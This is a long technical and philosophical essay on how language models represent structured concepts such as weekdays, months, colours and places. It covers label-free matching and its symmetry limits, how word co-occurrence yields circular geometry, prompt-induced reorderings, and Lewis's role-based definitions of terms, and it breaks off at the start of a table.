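Even a perfect search cannot choose between matchings that fit equally well. The symmetries of a structure determine how many such matchings there are:

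| Structure | All possible matchings | Matchings that preserve every distance | Items right on average if one of these is chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day cycle | 5,040 | 14 | 1 of 7 |
| Twelve-month cycle | 479,001,600 | 24 | 1 of 12 |
| Line of ten evenly spaced numbers | 3,628,800 | 2 | 5 of 10 |

For the week, one of the 14 matchings gets all seven days right. The other six rotations get none right. Each of the seven reflections gets one right, because it keeps one day in place and moves the rest. That makes 14 correct days across 14 matchings, or one on average. Assigning the seven names at random also gets one right on average, because each name has a one in seven chance of being right.

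Distances can rule out 5,026 of the 5,040 ways to match the seven days to their names. This raises the chance of getting the whole week right from 1 in 5,040 to 1 in 14, but it doesn't raise the expected number of correct names. Symmetry leaves much less ambiguity when items lie on a line, because the only alternative to the correct order is the reverse.

A low matching rate for weekdays could therefore mean that the activations have no weekly order, or that they form a perfect circle that the search has rotated or reversed. To distinguish the two, a researcher can score the result against all 14 rotations and reflections of the week and keep the highest score. Random matchings also score higher under this rule, so the researcher has to score them the same way for comparison.

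### Irregularities and anchors

Irregular distances remove some of the symmetries. Suppose Saturday and Sunday are closer together than any other two neighbouring days. This rules out every rotation except the correct one, and it leaves a single reflection, which swaps Saturday with Sunday, Friday with Monday and Thursday with Tuesday. Wednesday keeps its place, so the distances identify it but do not distinguish Tuesday from Thursday. A second irregularity could settle the direction, for example if Friday were closer to the weekend than Monday is. Seasons could have a similar effect on the months, but if the winter months were bunched evenly around January, spring and autumn would still be interchangeable.

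Both tables have to be irregular. If the target is an ideal seven-step cycle, rotating or reversing its labels leaves its distances unchanged, so all 14 matchings give the same sum however uneven the model's circle is. To identify which point is Tuesday, a researcher needs an irregular target, such as people's ratings of how similar the days are. A map of cities is already irregular. The irregularities also have to be larger than the noise. On the timeline above, only the longer last gap distinguishes forwards from backwards, and a small error in the measured distances could hide it.

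Another way to break a tie is to reveal a few matches in advance. These known items are called anchors. Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, build on an existing method that describes every other item *x* by its distances to the anchors *a*₁ to *aₘ*:

$$r(x)=\big[\,d(x,a_1),\ d(x,a_2),\ \dots,\ d(x,a_m)\,\big]$$

Items in two systems probably correspond if their lists of distances to the anchors are similar. With Monday as the only anchor, Tuesday and Sunday are both one day away, so both have the list [1]. With Monday and Tuesday as anchors, Wednesday has [2, 1] and Sunday has [1, 2]. Any two anchors give every day of the week a different list. Two anchors are also enough for the months, unless they are six months apart. With January and July, for example, February and December both have [1, 5]. A flat map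 needs three anchors that do not lie on one line, because a point and its mirror image across the line through two anchors are the same distances from both.

Researchers usually measure an item's closeness to an anchor by cosine similarity. Yu and colleagues instead measure how much the network's output changes along the path from the item to the anchor. This distance is meant to stay the same even if two networks bend the same manifold differently.

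### Ninety-three colours

The colour study by Kawakita and colleagues shows how much the results of matching without labels can differ from those of RSA. In the study, 426 people with typical colour vision (colour-neurotypical) and 257 with red-green colour blindness (colour-atypical) rated how different the two colours in a pair looked, from 0 to 7. The pairs came from a set of 93 colours. The researchers averaged the ratings within each group to get one table of distances per group.

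They then asked two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate the same pairs, giving each colour as a hex code, the six-character notation used on web pages. For comparison, they calculated distances in two standard colour systems. RGB describes a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, and LAB is designed to reflect the differences people see. A colour counted as matched if its highest weight in Γ was for the same colour in the other table. Guessing would match one colour in 93, or 1.1%.

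| Compared with colour-neurotypical people | RSA correlation | Colours matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-atypical people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

The LAB colour space correlated with human judgements nearly as well as GPT-4 did, and better than GPT-3.5, but the search matched 85 colours correctly for GPT-4 and four for LAB. Although GPT-4's ratings also correlated at 0.67 with those of the colour-atypical group, the search matched only one colour between them.

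One reason for the gap is that RSA scores depend heavily on broad categories. If two tables both place reds close to other reds and far from blues, they correlate well even if the individual reds are mismatched. Roads and Love measured the same effect with birds, musical instruments and fruits. Starting from a correct pairing of words and images, they swapped two items at a time and recalculated the correlation between the tables. Swapping two items from the same group, such as a pear and an apple, lowered the correlation by 0.16% on average, compared with 1.31% for items from different groups. Fine distinctions therefore have little effect on the correlation, but matching individual items depends on them.

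This explains GPT-3.5 well, because its wrong matches tended to be with similar colours. It doesn't explain LAB, whose colours were often matched with quite different ones. The cause may be that hues form a rough wheel, so a rotated or reflected matching might fit about as well as the true one. RSA doesn't have this problem because the labels fix the matching. A researcher could check this by comparing the sum for the true matching with the lowest sum the search found. If the true matching has the lower sum, the search missed it. If not, a wrong matching fits the distances at least as well.

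GPT-4's result is good evidence that its ratings have the fine structure of human colour judgements, and that it wasn't simply computing RGB or LAB distances. The researchers could not access GPT-4's activations and compared only its answers, so the result isn't evidence about the activations. A version of GPT-4 that saw patches of colour instead of codes had a slightly lower matching rate.

### Words, images and sentences

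Roads and Love compared vectors learned from text with vectors learned from images and found that the correct matching stands out more when there are more items. But they sampled matchings whose accuracy they already knew and did not search for the best one. A search could still go wrong, because some incorrect matchings agree better than the correct one. Roads and Love measured how often this happens on a scale from 0, where every incorrect matching agrees better than the correct one, to 1, where none does. Sets of ten concepts scored only 0.50. Adding a third set of vectors, based on sounds, raised the score to 0.61.

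The choice of concepts matters too. In the smallest sets tested, the words that children learn earliest scored 0.65 and random words scored 0.53. The main image vectors, however, came from counts of which labelled objects appear together in pictures, so each scene was already divided into named objects. Vectors from a network that processed the pixels directly also aligned fairly well with text.

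Translation between languages was an early application. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) describes two ways to align word vectors without a dictionary. Alexis Conneau and co-workers trained a translator in 2017, and David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola matched distances with a Gromov–Wasserstein method in 2018. Many such methods also used information not contained in the distances, such as word frequencies or words that two languages share. Unrelated languages usually share fewer words, so success with related languages is weak evidence that distances alone would be enough for any pair.

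Newer studies also use both approaches. Schnaus and colleagues match distances. Jha, Zhang and colleagues train a translator between text-embedding models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). Dar first matches distances among a few landmarks and then fits a linear map.

| Study | What is matched | Method | Candidates per item | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schnaus and colleagues | Average image vector and average text vector of each class | Distances | 10 | Up to 80% on one image collection and 100% on another |
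| Schnaus and colleagues | Clusters of unlabelled images, and class names | Distances | 10 | Up to 51% of images |
| Jha and colleagues | Texts in two embedding models | Trained translator | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Dar | Texts in two embedding models | Distances among 20 or 30 landmarks, then a linear map | 8,192 | 96–100% |

The first row still relies on some labels, because averaging all the pictures of cats requires knowing which pictures belong together, even if the word "cat" never appears. In the second row, an algorithm forms the clusters without labels, and accuracy falls sharply but remains well above the 10% expected by chance.

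Schnaus and colleagues also tried larger problems, drawn from collections of 100 classes. They matched sets of fewer than 40 classes with high accuracy, but they had used the true pairs to choose the sets whose image and text distances agreed best. The result therefore shows only that some sets of this size can be matched. Their solver becomes impractical for much larger problems because its running time grows with the fifth power of the number of items, so doubling the items makes it about 32 times slower.

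Jha and colleagues' translator never sees the same text in both models. They trained it on a million short texts from each model, and the two sets did not overlap. Training combines several requirements:

- A second network must be unable to distinguish translated vectors from real ones.
- Translating a vector into the other model's space and back must return roughly the original.
- The similarities between texts must survive the translation.

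Distances contribute to the training but do not determine the result on their own. For one pair of models, leaving out the similarity requirement reduced accuracy from 91% to zero, and so did leaving out the round trip. The translator also needed a lot of data, reaching 81% with 50,000 vectors from the source model but only 1% with 10,000.

Some of the perfect scores are less impressive because three of the five models were derived from the same earlier network, BERT, and texts could be matched between them almost perfectly without any translation. For models with different origins, Jha and colleagues tried Gromov–Wasserstein alignment. It matched practically none of the texts, even though both models had processed the same 8,192 texts, which gave it an advantage. The trained translator worked less well with CLIP, a model of images and text, where its accuracy ranged from zero to 72%. On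 medical records, which differ greatly from its training texts, its accuracy ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the models.

Dar's method suggests that the number of items was part of the problem for distance matching. It sorts each model's texts into 20 clusters and matches the cluster centres by choosing the assignment π that maximises

$$\sum_{i,j} S^{A}_{ij}\,S^{B}_{\pi(i)\,\pi(j)}$$

*Sᴬ* and *Sᴮ* are the tables of similarities among the centres. For one-to-one matchings, maximising this sum is the same as minimising squared differences, because expanding the square gives two terms that do not depend on π and a third that is minus twice the sum. Dar repeats the clustering and matching 30 times to average out mistakes, then uses the matched centres as anchors to find approximate partners for individual texts. He uses these partners to fit a rotation of one space onto the other, which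 he refines repeatedly. One pair of models needed 30 clusters instead of 20.

The whole process takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while the trained translator needs one to seven days on a graphics processor. After the first rotation, translated vectors have cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.44 with their true partners. Refinement raises these to between 0.49 and 0.71, which is enough to pick the right text out of 8,192 almost every time. Both methods still have some help, because the texts for the two models come from the same collection and so cover the same topics in similar proportions.

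### Days, cities and numbers inside a model

None of these studies matches weekdays, places or numbers by their activations inside a language model. For weekdays, a computer can try all 5,040 matchings, which avoids the problem of local optima. But matching weekdays this way would add little to RSA. The sum of squared differences and the RSA correlation rank the matchings in the same order, for the reason just given for Dar's method. The search therefore returns the 14 correct versions of the week exactly when no other ordering correlates as well, which is also when RSA's shuffling test gives its lowest possible p-value. The search always returns some best matching, even for seven unrelated words, so a researcher would have to compare the weekdays' fit with the fits for many such sets of words to interpret it.

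Cities would make a better test, because their real distances are irregular and there are enough of them to make a lucky match very unlikely. The researcher would have to choose the subspace without using coordinates, for example by clustering the directions of a sparse autoencoder, because fitting a probe or SMDS projection to the map would use the labels. Two hundred cities are too many for an exact search, but landmarks like Dar's might make the problem manageable.

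The search would need more than one score, because most of the variation in the coordinates of Gurnee and Tegmark's places is between countries. A search could put every French city in France but mix up the cities within it, which would give few exact matches but a small average error in kilometres. Reporting both measures, along with the accuracy within countries, would show what the activations contain. Running the same search on ordinary word vectors would show how much of the result requires a language model.

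Whether numbers are matched correctly could depend on the choice of target. A logarithmic line has no symmetry, so in principle its distances are enough to identify every number. But GPT-J also places numbers with the same last digit close together, which could lead the search to a wrong matching unless the target includes the cycle of last digits.

A researcher could also match the items in one language model to those in another. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared 23 models and found that words have similar relations to one another across models. The study used known words, so it did not test matching without labels, but such matching would need these shared relations. If two models have the same irregularities in their weekday circles, a researcher who knows which activation is Tuesday in one could use them to find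 Tuesday in the other, which is impossible with an ideal cycle.

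## Where does the geometry come from?

Different language models arrange the same words in similar ways, so the geometry probably comes from something they share, such as the text they learn from. For months, years and US states, researchers can derive much of the geometry from counts of which words appear near each other. But a prompt can give familiar words a new arrangement, which counts from the training text do not explain on their own.

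### From word counts to a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, began with static word embeddings, which learn only from co-occurrence. Let *Pᵢⱼ* be the probability of finding words *i* and *j* near each other, and let *Pᵢ* and *Pⱼ* be their overall frequencies. For unrelated words, *Pᵢⱼ* equals *PᵢPⱼ*. The normalised co-occurrence measures the departure from this:

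$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}\;\approx\;\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

The co-occurrence score is 0 for words that appear together as often as chance predicts, 0.67 for words that appear together twice as often, and −0.67 for words that appear together half as often.

Training a standard word-embedding model roughly amounts to choosing vectors whose inner products reproduce the table *M*. When the vectors have few dimensions, the best choice depends on the table's leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by the table only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. If the eigenvector numbered *μ* has the entry Φ*ᵢμ* for word *i* and the eigenvalue *λμ*, the word's coordinate number *μ* is

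$$w_{i\mu}=\Phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}$$

To explain why months form a circle, it is therefore enough to find the eigenvectors of their part of the table.

Karkada and colleagues measured the table on 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. For two months, the entry depended mainly on the interval between them, so that January is related to March about as strongly as June is to August. The association fell roughly exponentially as the interval grew. (The entries for each month with itself did not fit this pattern, but a constant added to all of them changes only the eigenvalues.)

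A table with this property is circulant, which means that each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Write *C*(*m*) for the entry of two months that are *m* steps apart, and multiply the table by a cosine wave that completes *n* cycles per year. The result for month *i* is

$$\sum_m C(m)\cos\frac{2\pi n(i+m)}{12}=\Big[\sum_m C(m)\cos\frac{2\pi nm}{12}\Big]\cos\frac{2\pi ni}{12}$$

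This follows from the formula cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. The sine terms cancel because an interval of two months counts the same in both directions. The wave is only multiplied by the factor in brackets, so it is an eigenvector whatever the values of *C*. A sine wave of the same frequency is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue. For *n* = 1, the pair gives month *i* the coordinates cos(2π*i*/12) and sin(2π*i*/12), which place the twelve months like the hours on a clock face.

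The size of each pair depends on how quickly the association falls. For exponential decay and many evenly spaced items, its amplitude is proportional to

$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

Here *σ* is the interval over which the association shrinks by a factor of about 2.7, on a scale where the year has length 2. If *σ* = 1 (half a year), the first three amplitudes are 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15. Variance is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the first pair accounts for 59% of it, the second for 16% and the third for 7%. With only twelve items, the shares are similar (61%, 17% and 9%).

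A plot of the first two principal components therefore shows a circle, and later pairs of components add smaller waves. The second pair rises and falls twice a year, which bends the circle into a saddle in three dimensions. This explains the bend that Modell and colleagues had seen in Mistral's circles of days and months.

The predicted shapes closely matched both the word embeddings and activations from Gemma 2 2B. For the word embeddings, Karkada and colleagues fitted the principal components without "May", which is also a verb. The theory predicted the relative sizes of the waves but usually not their absolute scale, partly because it assumes the table has no negative eigenvalues, when the real one has many. The derivation covers only word embeddings, so the match with Gemma supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

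### Timelines, maps and linear probes

Years do not wrap round, so their table is not circulant. Exponential decay still produces sine and cosine waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. With *σ* = 1, the first component covers about two thirds of a sine wave and mostly rises from the earliest year to the latest. The second covers slightly more than one cosine wave, peaking at the middle year and reaching its low points near the earliest and latest years, so plotting the two components against each other gives an arch.

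Word embeddings of the years from 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curves, except for kinks around the two world wars. The kinks appear because Wikipedia has so many articles about those wars.

On a map, the waves run in two dimensions. US states are unevenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues had no exact formula for the eigenvectors and calculated them numerically, assuming that the association between states falls exponentially with distance. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the country, and similar patterns appeared in word embeddings, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B. The match is only qualitative. The researchers chose the theory's two parameters by eye, and for Gemma they skipped the strongest component, which distinguished states with two-token names such as West Virginia.

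These waves also explain why linear probes can recover coordinates. A probe computes a weighted sum of components, and a sum of slow waves can approximate a straight line. For positions along a cycle cut open at one point, one sine wave accounts for 61% of the variation, three for 83% and ten for 94%. On an open timeline with *σ* = 1, the first component alone accounts for 95%.

Karkada and colleagues prove that, with *r* components, the best probe's squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/*r* for a sequence and 1/√*r* for a map. Halving this bound takes about twice as many components for a sequence and four times as many for a map. A probe should therefore reach a high *R*² for places or dates whenever people tend to mention nearby ones together. This is consistent with the maps that other researchers recovered from word vectors alone.

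### Deleting the months' own statistics

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on passages that name two months, such as "from June to August". They set every month–month entry of the table to zero, the value for unrelated words, and recalculated the embeddings. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the deleted entries. According to the theory, embeddings with as many dimensions as words would reproduce the zeros.

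The missing information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August". Karkada and colleagues made a much smaller table with the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with zeros for all pairs of months, and the circle reappeared. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order.

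They selected the seasonal words by how strongly each word's associations with the months followed the calendar, so the selection relied on knowing the order of the months. Words drawn at random from the vocabulary also reduced the error, but more slowly.

To explain why the circle survives, they suppose that many words depend on a hidden quantity, the time of year *t*. Each word *i* is most common at its own time *tᵢ*:

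$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\big[1+g(t-t_i)\big]$$

The function *g* peaks at zero, falls as the two times move apart and averages zero over the year. If two words are related only through the season, averaging over the year gives

$$P(i,j)=P(i)\,P(j)\,\big[1+K(t_i-t_j)\big]$$

where *K*(Δ) is the average of *g*(*u*)*g*(*u* + Δ). For example, suppose that every word is 50% more common than usual at its peak and 50% rarer half a year later, following a cosine wave. Two words with the same peak will then appear together 12.5% more often than chance predicts, and two words with opposite peaks 12.5% less often.

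In this model, co-occurrence depends only on the interval between two words' peaks, which was an assumption in the earlier derivation. The table for all seasonal words is therefore circulant, and its leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months changes the table by a limited amount, however many seasonal words it contains. With enough seasonal words, the leading eigenvectors hardly change, so the months keep their places on the circle.

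### Overlap that helps

The deletion experiment worked only because the embeddings had far fewer dimensions than there were words. When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, their directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that independent and equally important features spread out like the corners of regular solids, which keeps their overlap small. They also noticed that correlated features sometimes merged, but had no general theory of such cases.

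Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, showed that overlap between correlated features can be useful. They trained a network to compress and reconstruct lists of which of 10,000 words occurred in a stretch of Wikipedia text. If *f* is the list, with 1 for each word present and 0 for each word absent, the reconstruction is

$$\hat f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{\top}Wf+b\big)$$

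Each column of *W* is one word's vector. "Christmas" is more likely to occur in a passage that contains "December", so the reconstruction improves if the two words' vectors point in similar directions. A passage that mentions every month gives little reason to expect "Christmas", and the contributions of the twelve months almost cancel. The months' vectors formed a circle, and so did the principal components of the word counts.

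Whether a circle forms depends on how many dimensions the network has. For twelve artificial features with cyclic correlations, the network learned a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten it placed the features in opposite pairs, and with twelve it made them all perpendicular. In the Wikipedia networks, the months also stopped forming a circle as the number of dimensions grew, while Roman numerals stayed in order up to a higher number of dimensions. A model trained on text in which the months are cyclically correlated may therefore not arrange them in a circle.

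Prieto and colleagues also trained a network whose geometry could not have come from co-occurrence. Given two large US cities, it had to predict the direction from one to the other (Seattle is north-west of Denver, for example). No pair appeared more than once, so the network had no correlations between cities to exploit. A linear probe still located held-out cities with an *R*² of 0.98. Removing the subspace that held the coordinates cut accuracy from 98% to 22%, while keeping only that subspace left it at 93%. The map formed here because predicting directions required the coordinates.

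### Arches and waves in any smooth data

The derivation from co-occurrence uses no property specific to language. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) studies votes cast in the US House of Representatives in 2005. Some ways of plotting such data produce a horseshoe, and the paper proves that a hidden ordering creates this shape when only the distances between similar items are informative. With years, for example, if 1900 has almost nothing in common with either 1960 or 2000, its distances to them are nearly equal. A straight line cannot reproduce those distances, so the plot bends.

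Waves in principal components are as easy to misread as arches. If many temperature records drift at random, each day is similar to the day before, but no record oscillates. The similarity between two days falls with the time between them, so the principal components are still approximately sine and cosine waves.

When items form an arch in a language model, their order along it is real information, but the bend may not be. For instance, Tiblias and colleagues found that twentieth-century events fitted a half-circle, but any smooth timeline can produce a similar curve. A closed circle is better evidence of a cycle, because the last item has to be about as close to the first as to its other neighbour.

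However, smooth decay cannot explain the strong periods of 2, 5 and 10 in GPT-J's representations of numbers, because it always gives slow waves more weight than fast ones. These periods require similarities that repeat, as when numbers with the same last digit appear in similar contexts.

### New geometry from a prompt

The training text fixes a word embedding, but a language model's activations also depend on the prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, tested whether a prompt alone could create a new geometry. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", at random on a four-by-four grid, then gave Llama 3.1 8B a long list of words from a random walk on the grid, so each word was a neighbour of the one before.

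As the list grew, the average activations of the words moved into a grid. To measure this without relying on plots, Park and colleagues calculated the total squared distance between neighbours:

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

Here *hᵢ* is the average activation of word *i*, and *Aᵢⱼ* is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. This total reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting a valid next word. Simply copying neighbours seen earlier in the prompt would not have produced the same learning curve.

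The result was different when the words already had a strong order. When Park and colleagues arranged the weekdays in a scrambled ring, the first two principal components still showed the normal week, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, the model learned to predict neighbours on the scrambled ring, so the largest components did not best reflect the task.

A preliminary intervention on rings of unrelated words moved a word's activation to another word's position in the first two components. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 61% of cases, compared with 20% without the intervention. Using three components raised the figure to 77%, which suggests that the first two captured only part of what the model used.

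David and Fomin (2026), in *Context is King*, replaced the long list of examples with an explicit rule. Their prompts gave a scrambled order of the weekdays and stated that the normal order no longer applied. They averaged activations at the last token of the prompt over different questions and statements about each day, and used RSA to compare the averages with both orders. They also replaced the activation of the day in a question with that of another day and checked whether the model named the day after the new one. These are the results for weekdays:

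| Model | RSA, scrambled order | RSA, normal order | Expected answer after swap, scrambled order | Expected answer after swap, normal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.60 | −0.06 | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.72 | 0.06 | 89% | 48% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.81 | −0.03 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.87 | −0.03 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.10 | 0.44 | 89% | 100% |
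| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.67 | −0.01 | 100% | 100% |

In the three largest models, the scrambled order replaced the normal one in the geometry, and the swaps worked under both orders. Qwen 3.5 9B mostly kept the normal order of the week. The swap percentages come from the layer where swaps worked best. In the smaller models, swaps worked only in early layers, where writing the activation into the wrong token could also change the answer.

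Several differences could explain why the normal week dominated in the experiment by Park and colleagues but not in this one. Park and colleagues used examples, while David and Fomin stated a rule. Park and colleagues also measured activations at the words themselves. When David and Fomin did the same in Gemma 4 31B, they too found the normal order, and the scrambled order replaced it only towards the end of the sentence. Finally, Park and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, which barely represented the scrambled order even when David and Fomin stated it as a rule (RSA of 0.08).

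A rule could also change the type of structure. When the prompt arranged the weekdays in a family tree, the large Gemma and Qwen models grouped them by level (RSA of 0.67 and 0.68) and the cycle disappeared. The models also grouped 31 unrelated nouns by level (0.73 and 0.63). Parents and children were the furthest apart, so the result was not a faithful tree, and David and Fomin do not claim that it was.

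For lists, closure is the distance between the first and last items divided by the typical distance between neighbours. A closed ring has a ratio of about 1. In Gemma 4 31B, the ratio was 2.09 for a plain list of days and fell to 1.09 when the prompt added that the last day leads back to the first. Mentioning the two days together without stating this relation gave a ratio of 2.19, so the ring closed because of the stated relation and not because the two names appeared together. The effect was weaker in Qwen 3.5 27B, where the ratio fell from 1.96 to 1.36.

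The results for months need more caution, because many of the prompts asked what comes one to six steps after a month. Neighbouring months share five of their six correct answers, so averages of the answers a model is preparing would follow the new order even without a map of the months. Weekdays avoid this problem because the six answers are always the other six days. The scrambled weekdays also appeared when the prompt only mentioned a day or told a short story.

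The swaps show that the model carries forward the identity of the day and applies the order in the prompt. David and Fomin describe them as evidence that the model uses the new map, but it could instead find the new day in the list and read off the next item, without using distances. The models' mistakes fit this explanation. The largest Gemma and Qwen models were always right about one step in the new order, but averaged only 57% and 44% correct over one to six steps when they had to answer immediately. When instructed to work one step at a time, they were almost always right. David and Fomin acknowledge that they did not identify which geometric direction carries the effect.

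### Traces of text or knowledge of the world?

The geometry may be a by-product of text statistics, which would make it weak evidence of understanding, or the statistics may reflect the structure of the world, which the model learns and uses. Knowing where the geometry came from does not settle which is true. "Ski" appears near "December" because snow falls in winter in the places that dominate English text, so a circle derived from word counts still reflects the real year. But a word embedding has the same circle, even though it cannot answer questions about the calendar.

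Cases where the text and the world differ are more informative. All years are the same length, yet the world wars distort the timeline in word embeddings, and recent years are further apart in GPT-2. In these cases the geometry follows the text. The word "May" is a counterexample. On its own, it lies off the circle of months in Gemma 2 2B, but when the prompt makes clear that it is a month, the model uses that context to correct the ambiguity in the word counts, and the distortion fades from layer to layer.

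Interventions distinguish between the readings more directly. GPT-2's calendar circles fit the first reading, because the model cannot do calendar arithmetic. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, moving a day around the circle changes the answer, so the circle is more than a trace of the data, even if the addition itself happens in base ten. Claude's curve of character counts is the best example of a model using a shape that smooth data would produce anyway.

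New structures introduced in a prompt offer another test, because the training text contains no statistics about them. The random walks of Park and colleagues are weaker evidence than they seem, because a walk itself produces co-occurrences. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the model computes these statistics from the prompt, and their theory reproduces the distortion at the edges of the grid, which Park and colleagues attribute to how often each word appears. The closure experiment is harder to explain by co-occurrence, because naming two days together had no effect unless the prompt also stated the relation. It is the clearest sign that a large model's geometry can depend on what a text means as well as on which words appear together.

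A stricter test for the calendar would be to train a language model on text with the seasonal associations removed. If the circle disappeared but the model still answered questions about months correctly, the circle would be a by-product. If the answers also got worse, that would suggest the model relies on either the circle or the statistics that produce it, and only intervening on the circle could show which.

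## Is a place in a structure the same as a conceptual role?

Many philosophers hold that a concept's role makes it the concept it is. The role covers what leads a thinker to apply the concept, what follows from it and how it combines with other concepts. A point on a circle of weekdays is also defined by its relations to other points, but the circle and the conceptual role can occur separately, so finding the circle is not necessarily finding the concept of Tuesday. GPT-2 arranges the weekdays in a circle but cannot do calendar sums, while Llama 3.1 8B does the sums with a mechanism other than the circle.

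### Defining a word by its place in a theory

The philosopher David Lewis worked out an exact version of role-based definition. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) gives a general method for defining a theory's new terms, and *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) applies it to the mind.

His example is a detective who tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and Z took a lead pipe from X in the billiard room. The guests have never heard these three names, but they understand them because the story gives each one a role. If the story turns out to be true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of nobody else, the guests have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

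Lewis calls the new names T-terms and the words that the audience already understands O-terms. His method has three steps:

1. Write the whole theory as one long sentence.
2. Replace every T-term with a variable. The result is a formula *T*[*x*₁, …, *xₙ*] that contains only O-terms.
3. Define the T-terms as names for the members of the one sequence of things that makes the formula true.

In symbols, with ι meaning "the one and only", the definition is

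$$(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\iota(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;T[x_1,\dots,x_n]$$

The weaker statement, that at least one sequence fits the formula, is called the Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who proposed replacing theoretical terms with variables in this way.

Suppose the names of the weekdays are new, and the only relevant O-term is *S*(*x*, *y*), which means that *y* is the day after *x*. The formula for the week is then

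$$S(x_1,x_2)\wedge S(x_2,x_3)\wedge\dots\wedge S(x_6,x_7)\wedge S(x_7,x_1)$$

Seven sequences fit the seven clauses, because the list can start on any day, but Tuesday should be the second member of the only sequence that fits. Lewis argues that if several sequences fit a theory, its terms name nothing, much as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. By this standard the seven clauses fail to define "Tuesday".

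We can repair the definition by adding that most offices close on *x*₆ and *x*₇ and open on the other days. Only one sequence then fits, and Tuesday is the second day after the pair on which offices close. (Two sequences would still fit if the O-term were "is next to", which has no direction.) So a definition of this kind is less purely relational than it looks, because it depends on words such as "offices" and "the day after", which must already have a meaning.

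Lewis also allows for mistakes. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 and the right time was 11:37, the story is true of nobody. The names should still refer to the people who fit it best, provided that they fit well enough and nobody else fits equally well. *Naming the Colours* (1997) makes the same allowance for colours, which may not fit everything people believe about them. We need the same allowance for language models, since few of them handle the calendar without errors.

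The formula for the week is about days and cannot be about activations, because no activation is the day after another. For the mind, Lewis uses causal relations instead. He would collect the platitudes about how mental states, sensory stimuli and behaviour affect one another, and define each mental state as whatever occupies its place in that network. If physiologists then found that a particular neural state occupies the place of pain, it would follow, without any extra assumption, that pain is that neural state.

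A researcher who claims that a pattern of activations is a model's concept of Tuesday needs a similar argument. The clauses of the concept's role might be that the phrases "Tuesday" and "the day after Monday" both tend to produce the pattern, and that the pattern tends to produce "Wednesday" when the prompt asks for the next day. Neither clause involves distances among activations, which matter to such a role only if they affect what produces the patterns or what the patterns produce.

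### Meaning as use in thought

Conceptual role semantics extends the idea from theories to thought in general. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, the view's many versions all look for an item's meaning in what a thinker does with it, not in what it is made of. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, traces the view to Ludwig Wittgenstein and Wilfrid Sellars, and its contemporary form to papers by Gilbert Harman and Hartry Field.

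Harman distinguishes the use of symbols in thought from their use in conversation. In a passage reproduced in *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, he treats calculation as the basic use of symbols. Someone who adds a column of figures is normally not communicating anything, even to themselves, but the figures have meaning because of how the person calculates with them.

In the 1998 version of his entry, Block counts both a thought's actual effects and the effects it would have had if other states had been different as part of its role. An intervention on a language model tests claims about the second kind. Block leaves out effects that have nothing to do with meaning, such as the way happy thoughts may strengthen the immune system. Similarly, an activation of "Tuesday" may have effects that come only from how common the word is.

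Philosophers disagree about whether a concept's role includes its relations to external objects. Harman holds that it does. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, argues for a two-factor theory, which treats the role inside the head and the connection to the world as separate parts of meaning.

### Position, use in text and inference

Writers on language models use "role" for at least three different things, and the methods in this field do not all measure the same one:

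| Sense of "role" | Example for Tuesday | Methods that measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Position in a similarity space | One step from Monday and Wednesday, three from Friday and Saturday | RSA, SMDS, optimal-transport alignment, clustering of sparse autoencoder directions |
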